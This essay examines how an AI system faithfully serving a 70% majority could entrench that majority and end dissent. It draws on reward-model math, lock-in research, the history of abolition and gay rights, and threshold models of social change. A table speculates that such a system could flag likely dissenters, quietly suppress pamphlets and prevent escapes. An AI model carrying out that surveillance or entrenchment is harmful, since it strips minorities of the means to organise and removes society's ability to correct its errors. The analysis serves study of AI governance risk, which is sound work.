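# Permanent Majority Rule under Powerful AI and the Loss of Future Dissent

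## What permanent majority rule would mean

Permanent majority rule is a hypothetical condition in which one majority's view governs a society and the people who reject it have lost every realistic way of becoming the majority. Ordinary majority rule is only a method for settling disagreements, in which the option with more than half the votes binds everyone, including those who voted against it. In its favor, the mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, with two options, majority voting is the only rule that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and lets a single changed vote break a tie. But it is fair over time only if the losers can keep arguing, win people over and try again. A very capable AI system could put their ability to do so in doubt, even if it did exactly what most people wanted.

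Writers worried about the power of majorities long before AI. Alexis de Tocqueville, a French writer who toured the United States in the 1830s, wrote in *Democracy in America* that a king could control what people did, while a majority could also influence what they were willing to think. He took some comfort in American majorities' lack of the administrative machinery to enforce their wishes in detail. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that social pressure can be harder to escape than many laws. He added that silencing an opinion robs later generations as well as living ones, because the opinion may be true.

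### A country of 10 million people

In a hypothetical country of 10 million people, 70% hold one view on a moral question, such as how to treat animals or when a doctor may help a patient die, and 30% hold another. The government runs a capable AI system that faithfully does what the 70% want. The example does not establish which side is right.

Dissent means holding, voicing or acting on a view that the majority rejects, so all 3 million are dissenters, including those who never tell anyone their view. Entrenchment means making a rule, a value or a group's power hard for later people to change. The philosopher Evan Williams gives an American example in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* (2015). In 1861 Congress passed the Corwin Amendment, which would have denied the federal government the power to abolish slavery and blocked any further amendment on the matter. Too few states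 ratified it, and slavery ended four years later. Successful entrenchment could lead to value lock-in, a state in which one set of values is very likely to keep governing a society for a very long time.

A long run of election wins does not make majority rule permanent. Japan's Liberal Democratic Party governed without a break from 1955 to 1993 and then lost power, because its opponents had kept their parties and seats in parliament and could still attract voters. The 70% could likewise win every election for forty years while the 3 million kept making converts. Elections could still take place on schedule under permanent majority rule, but with the same result each time.

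Unlike a permanent majority, a dictator rules whether or not most people agree, and has to fear them. In the country of 10 million, most people do agree with the arrangement, and many of them would call it democratic. Daily life for the 3 million in the minority might feel much the same as under a dictator, but they could not count on a discontented majority to join them.

The example also differs from the case that much of AI safety research has studied, in which an AI system pursues its own goals against its builders' wishes. The system here has no goals of its own, and it would pass a test that checked only whether it did what the majority wanted. Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, points out that training a system to win the approval of a pool of raters aligns it with that procedure but not necessarily with justice, and that popularity does not make a discriminatory policy just.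 Neuman also notes that, conversely, a model that resists a widespread prejudice may seem to fail to represent human values.

### How people's preferences reach an AI system

An alignment target is whatever an AI system's builders design it to serve, such as one person's instructions, a set of principles or the aggregated preferences of a population. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, define it more narrowly, as a data structure that developers can turn into an objective function, which is the quantity a model is trained to maximise. Juggins (2025), in *How to specify an alignment target*, describes three steps for getting from the broad sense to the narrow one: somebody has a general idea ("be helpful"), writes it out in enough detail for other people to argue about, and then translates it into material that a training process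 can use.

Ratings are one source of that material. People see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Developers then fit a reward model, a program that gives each answer a score, so that the gap between two scores predicts how often people prefer one answer to the other. They then train the AI system to produce answers that score well. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual formula, in which the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the two scores.

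If raters mirror the country's 70/30 split and there are only two possible answers, the majority's answer scores higher by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. In an idealised version of the training, a model that starts out giving both answers equally often ends up giving the majority's answer at odds of (7/3)^β to 1, where β measures how hard the training pushes towards high scores. The model gives the majority's answer 70% of the time at β = 1, 98.6% at β = 5 and more than 99.9% at β = 10. At that point, the answer held by 30% of people has almost disappeared from the model's output. Halpern and colleagues report that many developers also reduce split ratings to the majority's choice before training starts and treat the rest as noise.

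Ratings do not always favour the larger camp, though. When there are many candidate answers, the standard method ranks each one by how well it does on average against the others. This resembles the Borda count, a voting rule, and tends to reward compromise answers over ones that some people love and others hate. The majority's advantage is clearest on questions with two sides and no compromise between them.

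Surveys are another route. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to prompts on which people's values differ. The company compared their rankings with those of a model applying its Model Spec, which sets out how OpenAI's systems should behave, and found that they agreed about 80% of the time. It focused on preferences that participants shared, adopting some of the resulting changes and rejecting others. It left for later research the disagreements among participants, including cases where no single default would satisfy everyone.

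The Model Spec is an example of the third route, written principles. Developers write down rules or values and judge a model's answers against them, often using another model to do so. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Spec as an evolving document with a process for modifying its parts. The public can also supply the principles. Klingefjord and colleagues describe an exercise in which participants proposed statements and voted on each other's. The procedure favored statements with support across different clusters of people over those with the most total support. A statement that pleased all of the 7 million and none of the 3 million would do badly under that rule, so designers have alternatives to serving a bare majority.

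At present, the designers are mostly companies. Juggins observes that AI developers largely decide for themselves what their systems should serve, under some cultural and legal pressure, and that whoever controls this process holds the real power. The government in the example has taken that power and uses it on behalf of the 70%.

### The argument in five premises

The case for worrying about such a government runs as follows.

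1. Current majorities are probably wrong about some moral matters.
2. Societies corrected their past moral errors through dissent.
3. Dissent needs certain conditions, such as privacy, freedom to associate, somewhere to go and a chance of winning.
4. An AI system serving the majority could remove those conditions.
5. The removal could be permanent.

If all five premises are true, a faithful AI system could make a moral error permanent. Because premises 4 and 5 are only about what could happen, the argument by itself shows that a risk exists but not how large it is. If premise 5 is false, the result is a bad period that eventually ends. If premise 1 is false, silencing the 3 million may still be a serious injustice, but society loses no correction that it needed.

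### Why the majority is probably wrong about something

Williams offers both historical and probabilistic evidence for premise 1. His claim is stronger than the premise requires. He thinks liberal Western societies, and the United States in particular, are probably committing a moral catastrophe without knowing it. By that he means serious, large-scale wrongdoing (closer to death or slavery than to insult) for which many members of society share responsibility.

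Williams's historical argument is an induction from other societies, almost all of which have done terrible things that their members sincerely thought acceptable. The Romans made real progress by abolishing human sacrifice, and congratulated themselves on it, while they still kept slaves and crucified people. Williams's parents grew up when Americans took racial segregation for granted, so if present values are correct, his generation is the first to find them obvious. He considers it naïve to assume that one's own generation is the first to get everything right.

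The obvious objection to this argument, that it judges the past by present values when those values are in doubt, is weaker than it seems. Either the present majority is right to condemn the Romans, which means whole societies can be badly wrong without noticing, or it is wrong to condemn them and so is already mistaken about something important.

The argument from probability is that a society can go wrong in so many ways that it is probably committing at least one moral catastrophe. It might be mistaken about who counts morally, what harms them, how much to punish, or what it owes to poor people abroad or to future generations. Suppose someone is 95% confident on each of 15 independent questions that current practice is not a catastrophe. The chance of being right on all 15 is 0.95 to the power of 15, or about 46%, which leaves about a 54% chance of at least one catastrophe. Williams considers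 this estimate conservative, since a full list would be longer and many items would deserve less than 95% confidence.

Williams's figure of 54% assumes that the 15 judgements are independent. If they all followed from a single moral theory, and so were all right or all wrong together, the chance of at least one error would be 5%. The true figure presumably lies somewhere between. His examples draw on quite different facts and principles (how conscious a pig is has little to do with how many people belong in prison), so a figure near 5% is hard to believe. The calculation is best read as an illustration, and the induction from history provides more of the support for his conclusion.

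Williams assumes moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, so a relativist will reject his conclusion. But the argument also works with a weaker version of Premise 1, that the majority holds some moral views its own members would give up if they knew more and thought longer. Those members would still lose something by their own standards if they never got the chance to revise those views.

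The 70% may well have the better view on the question that divides the country. But premise 1 covers everything the majority believes, and its mistakes may include some that nobody has yet questioned, so a society that lost dissent would also lose objections that no one has thought of yet. Williams concludes that a society should become quick to discover its errors and flexible enough to act on them. He is prepared to consider measures such as giving up some privacy so that researchers can collect more social and psychological data, which is hard to reconcile with premise 3, though he concedes that extreme measures of this sort might later need reversing.

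### What would support the other premises

Premise 2 is a claim about history, and the evidence for it consists of cases such as the abolition of slavery. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) say in *Convergence and Compromise* that much moral progress has come from advocacy and coalition-building among disenfranchised groups. They add that this cannot help everyone. For example, digital beings trained to endorse their situation would not campaign against it. It is harder for historians to show that dissent caused the progress, because growing wealth or new technology might have changed people's minds anyway. If people would have changed their minds without dissent, losing it would do less harm.

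The relevant evidence for premise 3 comes from social science research on how people behave when they think someone is watching, how small groups change the habits of large ones, and what happens when unhappy people can leave. Dissent has survived under some very harsh governments, so the useful question is how much of each condition dissent needs.

Researchers can study how present-day surveillance and AI persuasion affect people, but premise 4 requires extrapolating from those effects to a system that leaves dissenters no gaps. The 70% might also be content to get their policy and leave their opponents alone, though they could end dissent without voting against it. They might ask only for less crime and better law enforcement, and get a country where the 3 million can no longer meet without the government knowing.

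Premise 5 has the least direct evidence, because nobody has yet run a society with such a system. The indirect evidence is technical reasoning about whether AI could keep an institution going, and political reasoning about whether 7 million people would stay united behind it. On the technical side, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-In*, argue that an institution run by artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the mental work people can do, could pursue its agenda for at least millions of years if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up and gave it the means to defend itself. They stress that they are mainly claiming this is feasible, not that it is likely. A single country of 10 million, with neighbours it does not control, falls well short of their condition.

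Lock-in might also happen without anyone planning it. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) starts from the fact that people can never list everything they value, so any objective they give an AI system will omit things that later turn out to matter. In its scenario, a system from 2026 gives too little weight to the possible sentience of digital beings. By 2050 people see the mistake, but the system has become too entrenched to modify. The scenario assumes the entrenchment that premise 5 has to establish, but it describes a separate kind of failure. The citizens of 2050 have changed their minds and cannot act on it, whereas in the country of 10 million the new opinion might never form.

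## Minority moral views that later became consensus

If dissent corrected past moral errors, as premise 2 holds, it took a long time. In the United States, 177 years passed between the first organised protest against slavery and the constitutional amendment that abolished it. About 90 years separated the first American gay rights society from nationwide same-sex marriage. Both causes began with a handful of people, and almost everyone around them thought they were wrong.

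### The abolition of slavery

In 1688 four Quakers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, wrote a petition that Mueller, in *Protest, 1688*, calls the first organised protest against slavery in the Americas. The full text appears in *1688 Germantown Quaker Petition Against Slavery*. Quakers are a Protestant group who settle common questions in a series of local and regional meetings. The four men applied the Golden Rule to slavery, compared buying a slave to buying stolen goods, and warned that reports of Quaker slaveholding were discouraging Europeans from coming to Pennsylvania. They also invited anyone who disagreed to explain how Christians could have the right to do such things.

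The local Quaker meeting found the petition against slavery "so weighty that we think it not expedient for us to meddle" and sent it to the quarterly meeting, which sent it to the yearly meeting, which declined to judge it. None of them explained why. The petition was then forgotten until 1844, but other Quakers kept raising the subject. Milestone Documents' *A Minute against Slavery, Addressed to Germantown Monthly Meeting* counts at least fifteen such protests in the English-speaking world by 1750, nearly all by Quakers.

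Benjamin Lay, a Quaker who had seen slavery at first hand as a merchant in Barbados, refused in Pennsylvania to use anything that enslaved people had made. He wrote a book calling slaveholding Quakers apostates, which Benjamin Franklin printed, and published it without the committee approval that Quakers required for religious works. At the yearly meeting in 1738, he ran a sword through a hollowed-out Bible, spattering the people near him with red berry juice hidden inside. The Quakers expelled him that year. He settled nearby, kept attending meetings, and lived just long enough to hear that the yearly meeting had decided in 1758 to discipline members who bought and sold slaves. In 1776 it banned members from owning slaves. Pennsylvania passed a gradual abolition law in 1780, but according to BlackPast's *Germantown Quaker Petition Against Slavery (1688)*, the last enslaved person there was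 not freed until 1847.

In the summer of 1835 the American Anti-Slavery Society, a national abolitionist organisation, posted pamphlets to the South in bulk. A mob in Charleston, South Carolina, took them from the post office and burned them in front of a large crowd. The Postmaster General deferred to local opinion and declined to make southern postmasters deliver such mail. In South Carolina this was the opinion of a minority, because it excluded enslaved people, who outnumbered free people.

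Abolitionists also sent petitions to Congress. In May 1836 the House of Representatives resolved to set aside every petition about slavery without discussion, and it kept this "gag rule", in one form or another, until December 1844. The rule backfired, as petitions multiplied and northerners who had cared little about slavery began to worry about their own right to petition.

When the American Civil War began in 1861, abolitionists were still a minority even in the North, and the governing party had promised only to stop slavery from spreading. The Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery, passed in 1865, after four years of war. Dissent alone might not have ended slavery in that decade, but it is hard to see why the country would have split over slavery if nobody had objected to it.

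The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson uses this history to argue that good arguments seldom correct a moral error by themselves. According to Anderson (2015), appeals to the Golden Rule largely failed against biases that came from racism and unequal power. Even sympathetic thinkers had those biases. In a podcast interview, Examining Ethics' *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), she describes how the French philosopher Condorcet wanted immediate equal rights for women but thought most enslaved people should wait decades for freedom.

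On her account, the missing element was "contention", in which people reject a rule by their actions as well as their words, through petitions, boycotts, strikes and escapes. Enslaved people kept escaping to the North, and free workers did not travel south asking to be enslaved. This contradicted slaveholders' extensive writings claiming that enslaved people were better off than northern wage workers. Escape was illegal, so a state able to enforce every law would have prevented the escapes that provided some of the best evidence against slavery.

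Anderson also emphasises "experiments in living", in which people try a different rule and find out whether everyone affected can accept the results. *The Quest for Free Labor* (Anderson 2014) treats the labour systems that Haiti, Jamaica and the United States adopted after slavery as experiments of this kind. Freed people disputed the terms of their work, which helped settle what freedom meant.

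### The acceptance of same-sex relations

Henry Gerber, a postal worker in Chicago, founded the Society for Human Rights in 1924. Police arrested him within a year and the society collapsed. The founders of the Mattachine Society, which began in Los Angeles in 1950, organised it in secret cells so that a member who talked could name only a few others. At the time, gay sex was a crime in every state, and the federal government dismissed employees for being gay.

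Some members of that circle helped start a magazine, *ONE*, in 1953. The Los Angeles postmaster, Otto Olesen, refused to carry the October 1954 issue, calling it obscene, and two courts agreed with him. In *One, Inc. v. Olesen* (1958), the Supreme Court reversed their rulings in a single sentence, without hearing oral argument. Abolitionists had faced much the same obstacle in 1835, but no court had helped them.

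In 1961 Illinois became the first state to repeal its sodomy law, and protest had little to do with it. The state was rewriting its whole criminal code along lines recommended by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and professors, and few voters noticed the repeal. This counts somewhat against premise 2, since experts made the change quietly from inside the system. But most states did not follow for a decade or more, and the Supreme Court upheld Georgia's law as late as 1986. The Court reversed itself in *Lawrence v. Texas* (2003), which struck down the laws that remained in 13 states.

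*Moving a Mountain* (Rosenfeld, 2017) compared hundreds of questions repeated in American surveys and found that no other attitude had changed as much or as quickly as support for same-sex marriage, which rose from 11.6% in 1988 to 59.2% in 2016. According to Rosenfeld, prominent people were uniformly hostile to gay rights before 1992. Because persecution kept gay people hidden, most Americans knew nobody whose life might contradict what politicians and preachers told them. Bill Clinton's 1992 presidential campaign broke the consensus among prominent people, though he later signed two laws against gay rights. During the 1990s, many more people told friends and relatives that they were gay.

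Few experts foresaw the success of the campaign for same-sex marriage. Its opponents had far more money and organisation, and by 2008 its supporters had lost nearly three dozen state referendums in a row. Rosenfeld notes that many scholars thought pressing for marriage would do more harm than good. A human or AI adviser who reasoned well from the evidence available in 2008 might have told the movement to give up.

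In Gallup (2026) polls, support for legal same-sex marriage rose from 27% in 1996 to 71% in 2022 and 2023, then fell to 65% in May 2026. The fall is probably real, since each poll has a margin of error of about 4 points and chance alone would produce a 6-point difference slightly less than one time in twenty. Mulvihill and Thomson-Deveaux (2026) report that support is still declining among Republicans, 37% of whom are in favor, compared with 87% of Democrats. Opinion on same-sex marriage is therefore less clearly a consensus than opinion on slavery.

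### Changed minds and new generations

A country's opinion can shift because people change their minds, or because young people with different views replace old people who die. Kranjac and Wagmiller (2021), in *Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships*, separate the two with a method that the sociologist Glenn Firebaugh devised. It fits survey answers to an equation:

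acceptance = a + b × (year of survey) + c × (year of birth)

The part of the shift due to people changing their minds is b times the number of years that have passed. The part due to replacement is c times the rise in the average year of birth. Earlier studies that Kranjac and Wagmiller review found that changed minds mattered much more than replacement for attitudes to same-sex relationships, and that this held across age, sex, educational and religious groups.

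A rough calculation also suggests that changed minds account for at least about a third of the rise in American support for same-sex marriage between 1988 and 2016. Americans who turned 18 after 1988 made up a little under half of all adults by 2016. If 78% of them had supported same-sex marriage, the share Gallup found among adults under 35 in 2026, and nobody older had changed their mind since 1988, total support in 2016 would have been roughly 44%. It was actually 59%. Changed minds would account for more of the rise if some of the younger group also started out opposed.

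*Changing Attitudes Toward Same-Sex Marriage* (2021) used repeated surveys of the same people between 2008 and 2016, which makes it easier to see what came before a change of mind. More contact with gay men and lesbians, less religion and more education all contributed to the rise in support for same-sex marriage.

Kranjac and Wagmiller cite an analysis of American surveys from 2006 to 2014, which found that most changes in attitude came from younger generations replacing older ones, though views of gay people were an important exception. The Economist's *Societies change their minds faster than people do* also treats this replacement as the usual cause of change. If that is right, most moral change depends on children growing up to disagree with their parents. An AI system that tutored every child in the majority's values might prevent that change without altering any adult's views.

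### The stages the two cases share

Both movements had to go through the same five stages, but in different orders. The Quakers banned slaveholding among themselves decades before the mass mailings, and Illinois repealed its sodomy law before most Americans had heard an argument for repeal. The last column of the table is conjecture about what a capable AI system could have done for the majority at the time.

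| Stage | What it needed | What opponents did | What a capable AI system could have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding people who agree | Private conversation, and friends who would keep a secret | Police arrested Gerber; federal agents investigated the Mattachine Society | Pick out likely dissenters from their messages and contacts before they met |
| Reaching strangers | A willing printer and a postal service | A mob burned the mail in Charleston; Olesen refused to carry *ONE* | Stop every copy, or show it to almost nobody, without a public refusal that anyone could challenge |
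| Making the objection hard to ignore | Petitions, boycotts, escapes, coming out | The House set petitions aside; slave catchers pursued people who escaped; employers dismissed gay staff | Send each petitioner a courteous reply and pass nothing on; predict escapes and prevent them |
| Trying the new rule somewhere | A church or state free to differ from the rest | Congress made free states return people who had escaped; in 1996 it denied federal recognition to same-sex marriages | Apply one rule everywhere, with no local exceptions |
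| Changing the law for everyone | Voters, legislators or judges who could switch sides | Congress passed the Corwin Amendment; voters in many states banned same-sex marriage | Go on enforcing the old majority's wishes after opinion had moved |

Several of the measures in the third column failed because people could see them. The gag rule won the abolitionists new allies, and Olesen's refusal gave *ONE* a decision to challenge in court. If a system had quietly shown a pamphlet to fewer people, the pamphlet's writers would have had much less to complain about, and they might have concluded that nobody was interested.

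The same technology could also help dissenters. It could have improved the English of the Germantown petition, whose writers were native speakers of German and Dutch, and put them in touch with sympathisers elsewhere. Formal models of how views spread could address how much a movement can lose in its early stages and still grow.

Both movements may also have needed conditions that no movement could create for itself. In *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, the philosophers Buchanan and Powell argue that an inclusive morality, one that gives full standing to people outside one's own group, is a "luxury good". They compare people to water fleas, some species of which grow armour only if they detect predators. Similarly, people become hostile to outsiders when they detect signs of danger such as disease, scarcity or attack, and can be more generous when they feel safe.

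On this theory, growing safety and prosperity explain some of the change that premise 2 attributes to dissent. However, Buchanan and Powell claim only that these conditions are necessary, not that they are sufficient. Prosperity could have made white Americans more willing to listen to abolitionists, but it does not explain who would have raised the subject. The theory also fits abolition better than it fits the second case, which looks more like what Buchanan and Powell call "proper de-moralization", where people rightly stop condemning something that was never wrong.

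### Minority views that won and did harm

One objection is that the two cases are hand-picked. In both, the minority won and most people now approve of the result. Other minorities have won and done great harm.

Eugenics, the project of improving a population by controlling who has children, had few supporters when Francis Galton named it in 1883. Its supporters founded societies, published widely, won over professors and tried out compulsory sterilisation in Indiana in 1907, which other states then copied. The movement went through much the same stages as abolitionism. In 1927 the Supreme Court upheld Virginia's sterilisation law by eight votes to one, and over the following decades American doctors sterilised tens of thousands of people under such laws.

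Buchanan and Powell attribute the appeal of eugenics to the same mechanism, perceived threat. Eugenicists described people with supposedly bad genes as carriers of a disease that passed from parent to child. They wrongly believed that civilisation was in danger, and that belief was enough to convince them that the emergency justified setting aside ordinary rights.

Alcohol prohibition was another minority cause, and many abolitionists supported it. Its campaigners got it into the Constitution in 1919. In 1930 Senator Morris Sheppard, who had sponsored the amendment, said it was as likely to be repealed as a hummingbird was to fly to Mars with the Washington Monument tied to its tail. The country repealed it in 1933. Drinking fell under prohibition, but smuggling and gang violence grew, and so many people broke the law that its defenders could not hide how badly it was working.

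These cases refute any argument that a persecuted minority is probably right, or that a view must be sound because it won. In the blog post *The Intrinsic Value of Diversity* (2026), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel describes Olivia Bailey and Thi Nguyen's argument that a society still benefits when some of its members develop unusual moral visions, even though most of those visions will be mistaken.

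Suppose, for illustration, that 5 out of 100 minority views are right. A society that adopted all 100 would make 95 new mistakes. One that silenced all 100 would avoid those mistakes but permanently keep five old ones. A society that heard all 100 could look for the five, provided it had some way to tell them from the rest and could drop any wrong ones it adopted.

Anderson (2023), in *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, proposes judging whether a change in moral consensus was an improvement by looking at how it came about, without assuming in advance which side is right. If people reached the new view by reducing their biases, or by trying a new rule and learning from the results, that is some reason to think it an improvement. Abolition does fairly well on this test, because enslaved people's testimony and resistance were central to it. Eugenics does badly, because the people whom doctors sterilised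 had almost no say. The test is not completely neutral, because it assumes that the experience of everyone affected counts, which slaveholders denied. It is still more demanding than asking whether people today like the outcome.

The record is also biased in the other direction, because minorities who were right and lost for good tend to leave little trace. The Germantown petition was missing for more than 150 years and came back into print only when there was an abolitionist movement interested in it. Because nobody knows how many similar documents never resurfaced, it is impossible to tell from history how often a society silences people who are right.

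Eugenics and prohibition do support a weaker version of premise 2, in which dissent helps people find errors, including errors that earlier dissenters introduced. Once those policies were law, their critics had to persuade everyone else. Catholics and some geneticists attacked eugenics while it was still respectable, and opponents of prohibition organised against an amendment that its sponsor thought would never be repealed. An AI system built in 1925 to uphold American law and keep it unchanged would have preserved both policies.

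This version of the premise does not depend on approving of same-sex marriage either. In Gallup's latest poll, 32% of Americans said the law should not recognise it, a larger minority than the 27% who supported it in 1996. If today's opponents are right, the country will need their dissent to find out.

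## How a small minority can change a majority

A movement can fail because it loses one or two people early on, even if most of the population would eventually have joined it. The sociologist Mark Granovetter used a simple model of a crowd to show how this can happen.

### Granovetter's threshold model

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) considered choices that become safer as more people make them, such as joining a strike or a riot. Each person has a threshold, the share of the group that must act before that person will. Someone with a threshold of 0% will act even if no one else has, while someone with a threshold of 80% will act only once 80% of the group has.

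In Granovetter's example, 100 people stand in a square with thresholds from 0 to 99, one person at each number. The person at 0 breaks a window. The person at 1 sees one rioter and joins in, which is enough for the person at 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. Now suppose the person at 1 had a threshold of 2 instead. The person at 0 still breaks a window, but everyone else is waiting for at least two people to act, so the riot ends with one rioter. Granovetter imagines newspapers describing the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker, although 99 of the 100 people have the same thresholds in both.

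More generally, let r(t) be the share of people who have acted by step t, and F(x) the share whose thresholds are x or lower. Then

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

and the action stops spreading when it reaches a share r for which F(r) = r, because nobody else's threshold has been met.

Suppressing a few early dissenters can stop a change that most people would have joined. To prevent the riot, an authority would only have to make the person at 1 slightly more cautious. The other 98 would then stay quiet, never finding out how close they had come to joining.

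Real thresholds are unlikely to be so evenly spaced, but Granovetter found a similar jump when thresholds followed a bell curve with an average of 25. About 6 people in 100 end up acting if the standard deviation, a measure of how widely thresholds vary, is just under 12.2, but nearly all do if it is just over. Friendships can also change the result. Suppose people give a friend's behaviour twice the weight of a stranger's, and someone with a threshold of 50% sees that 48 people out of 100 have acted. If 20 of the 100 are friends, and 15 of those friends have acted, the perceived share is 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, and the person joins. Keeping friends apart could therefore stop some people from acting without anyone threatening them.

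The model assumes that people follow their thresholds exactly. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, relaxed this by giving each person a probability of acting:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(m(T − L)))

Here T is the person's threshold, L is the percentage already acting, and a smaller m means more randomness. With m at 0.2, someone 10 points short of their threshold acts about 12% of the time, and someone 25 points short acts less than 1% of the time. In simulations of groups of 100 at Granovetter's critical point, only a quarter of the groups reached nearly full participation under the exact rule. With the added randomness all of them did, because someone would eventually act before their threshold was met and keep participation growing. Groups of 1,000 reached nearly full participation faster, while groups of 10 remained unpredictable.

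This weakens the lesson about early dissenters. In a large population that is ready for change, arresting the known ringleaders may only delay the change, and an authority would have to keep dealing with new ringleaders. However, these results come from simulations, and Granovetter did not test the original model on real crowds. Both versions also describe people's behavior and take their preferences as given. The model can apply to bad causes too, and Granovetter suggested applying it to the growth of Nazi party membership in Weimar Germany.

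### Preference falsification

In *Sparks and prairie fires*, the economist Timur Kuran (1989) suggested where such thresholds might come from. He distinguished a person's private preference, the position they would take in a secret ballot, from the preference they express in public. Preference falsification occurs when social pressure leads someone to publicly state a view they do not privately hold.

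In Kuran's model, people choosing which side to support in public weigh their reputation against their integrity. Supporting a side brings more rewards as that side grows, but pretending to agree with it is uncomfortable. They ignore the question of which side would govern better, because one person's public stance has almost no effect on who governs. Let x be a private preference, from 0 (entirely for the government) to 1 (entirely for the opposition), and let S be the share of people expected to support the opposition openly. A person sides with the opposition when

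F(S) + N(x) > f(1 − S) + N(1 − x)

where F and f are the reputational benefits of joining the opposition and the government, and N is the benefit of being honest. In the simplest version, each function just equals the number in its brackets, and the condition becomes S > 1 − x. Someone with a private preference of 0.8 would then speak out on expecting more than 20% of the country to do the same.

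Suppose that most people in a country are at 0.8, but each expects only 5% to oppose the government openly. They all keep quiet, so the government looks popular and each of them has reason to think their own view is unusual. If a protest then raised the expected share to 21%, most of the country would change sides at once. Someone counting public statements would have had very little warning.

Kuran's main example is the Iranian revolution. In September 1977, 16 months before the Shah left the country, a CIA study found his position very secure. In June 1978 the Shah still believed that the demonstrators belonged to a fanatical fringe. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who was leading the revolution from exile, privately told associates that spring that the Shah would survive. In December 1978 Khomeini's aides were still looking for somewhere he could live when his French visa ran out the following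 April. Lenin also told an audience in early 1917 that older men like himself would not live to see Russia's great revolution, which began within weeks. Dissenters can therefore misjudge their chances as badly as rulers do, and might give up when they are close to winning.

Kuran chose revolutions that had surprised people, and nobody had good measurements of private opinion beforehand. His theory is better at explaining such revolutions than at predicting them, because a country full of secret dissenters can look as quiet as a contented one. Kuran also argues that revolutionary governments turn to repression and indoctrination partly because their leaders remember how quickly support for the last government collapsed. A minority that becomes the majority might want to entrench itself for the same reason.

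### Experiments on allies, consistency and tipping points

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked students to say which of three lines was as long as a fourth. Everyone else in the room with each student was working for Asch, and in 12 of the 18 rounds they all gave the same wrong answer. The subjects agreed with them in about 37% of those rounds, although people judging alone almost never made a mistake. When one other person gave the right answer, subjects went along with the majority only about a quarter as often. If that ally joined the majority partway through, the subject's errors rose sharply again.

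Asch's result suggests that isolating dissenters from each other could largely silence them. But his subjects could see the correct answer, and the ally only had to reassure them that they were seeing it correctly. People who doubt a moral consensus can't check their judgment by looking. The ally also helped subjects resist the majority, which is different from changing the majority's mind.

In 1969 the social psychologist Serge Moscovici and two colleagues tested whether a minority could change a majority's judgement. They showed 36 blue slides to groups of six women, two of whom were working for the experimenters. When those two called every slide green, the other women said "green" in 8.4% of their answers. This fell to 1.3% when the two said "green" for only 24 of the slides. In a later colour test, women who had heard the consistent minority also drew the line between blue and green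 in a different place, which suggests that the minority's influence went beyond politeness.

Moscovici and Personnaz (1980) reported a stranger result, that a minority could alter the afterimage people saw on a white screen once the slide was gone. In replication attempts published in 1998, the psychologist Robin Martin found no reliable effect specific to minorities. The original experiment is better evidence that consistency helps a minority than that minorities win, because even when a third of each group insisted that the slides were green, the others still answered "blue" more than nine times in ten.

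Minorities did much better in an experiment by Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*. The researchers divided 194 people into ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, members met in random pairs and each proposed a name for a photograph of a face. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they did not, and they saw only their partner's choice. Once a group had settled on a name, the researchers added confederates who always used a different one.

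In five groups, the confederates made up less than 25% of the members, and by the end an average of 6% of the other members were using the new name. In the other five, they made up between 25% and 31%, and at least 72% of the other members in each group adopted the new name. The largest minority to fail was 21% of its group. One pair of groups differed by a single confederate, and the minority succeeded only in the group with the extra one.

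The jump occurred because people chose the name most likely to match their next partner's, judging by roughly their last dozen encounters. Centola and colleagues calculated that it would take a larger minority to change people with longer memories, though still well under half the group. They do not expect the threshold to be 25% in every group.

Moscovici's minorities were larger than 25% and persuaded almost nobody, probably because nobody gained by agreeing with them. Centola's subjects had no attachment to the old name and lost money if they kept using it. People are attached to their moral convictions and usually lose no money by keeping them, and real dissenters may be punished or get tired. As the Annenberg School for Communication's *Research Finds Tipping Point for Large-Scale Social Change* points out, Centola's experiment is more about which behaviour people accept than about what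 they believe. Support for same-sex marriage in the United States had passed 25% by 1996 but took about 15 more years to reach half.

### The 3.5% figure for protest movements

The political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan collected data on 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006, most of which aimed to overthrow a government. Chenoweth later noticed that governments had almost always given way when at least 3.5% of the population took part in a campaign at its peak. In a country of 10 million, that would be 350,000 people.

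Chenoweth (2020), in *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule*, describes the rule as a tendency, not a law. Bahrain's 2011–2014 movement failed although more than 6% of the population had joined it, and Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025) cites Brunei as another exception. Most successful nonviolent movements, however, never reached 3.5%. The success rate of civil resistance has also fallen, from 65% in the 1990s to under 34% since 2010.

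Chenoweth attributes part of this fall to security forces, who now change sides less often. In 2000, Serbian police ignored an order to fire on a crowd in Belgrade, and some later said they thought they had seen a friend or cousin in it. Governments have since trained their forces to resist such sympathy or brought in foreign troops, as Bahrain did with Saudi forces.

The underlying research is also disputed. Crabtree and Holbein (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, reanalysed Chenoweth and Stephan's work and found misreported results and estimates that changed under modest, reasonable adjustments. They conclude that the work gives no clear basis for thinking that nonviolent campaigns are much more effective than violent ones. They dispute that comparison, not the 3.5% figure.

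Even if the figure is sound, it does not mean that 3.5% of a population can overrule the rest. Chenoweth, quoted by the Commons Library, says that a large protest is usually "the tip of the iceberg", with much broader support behind it. If 70% of the country sincerely backed the government, 350,000 people in the streets might not have that support.

### Holding a population below its tipping point

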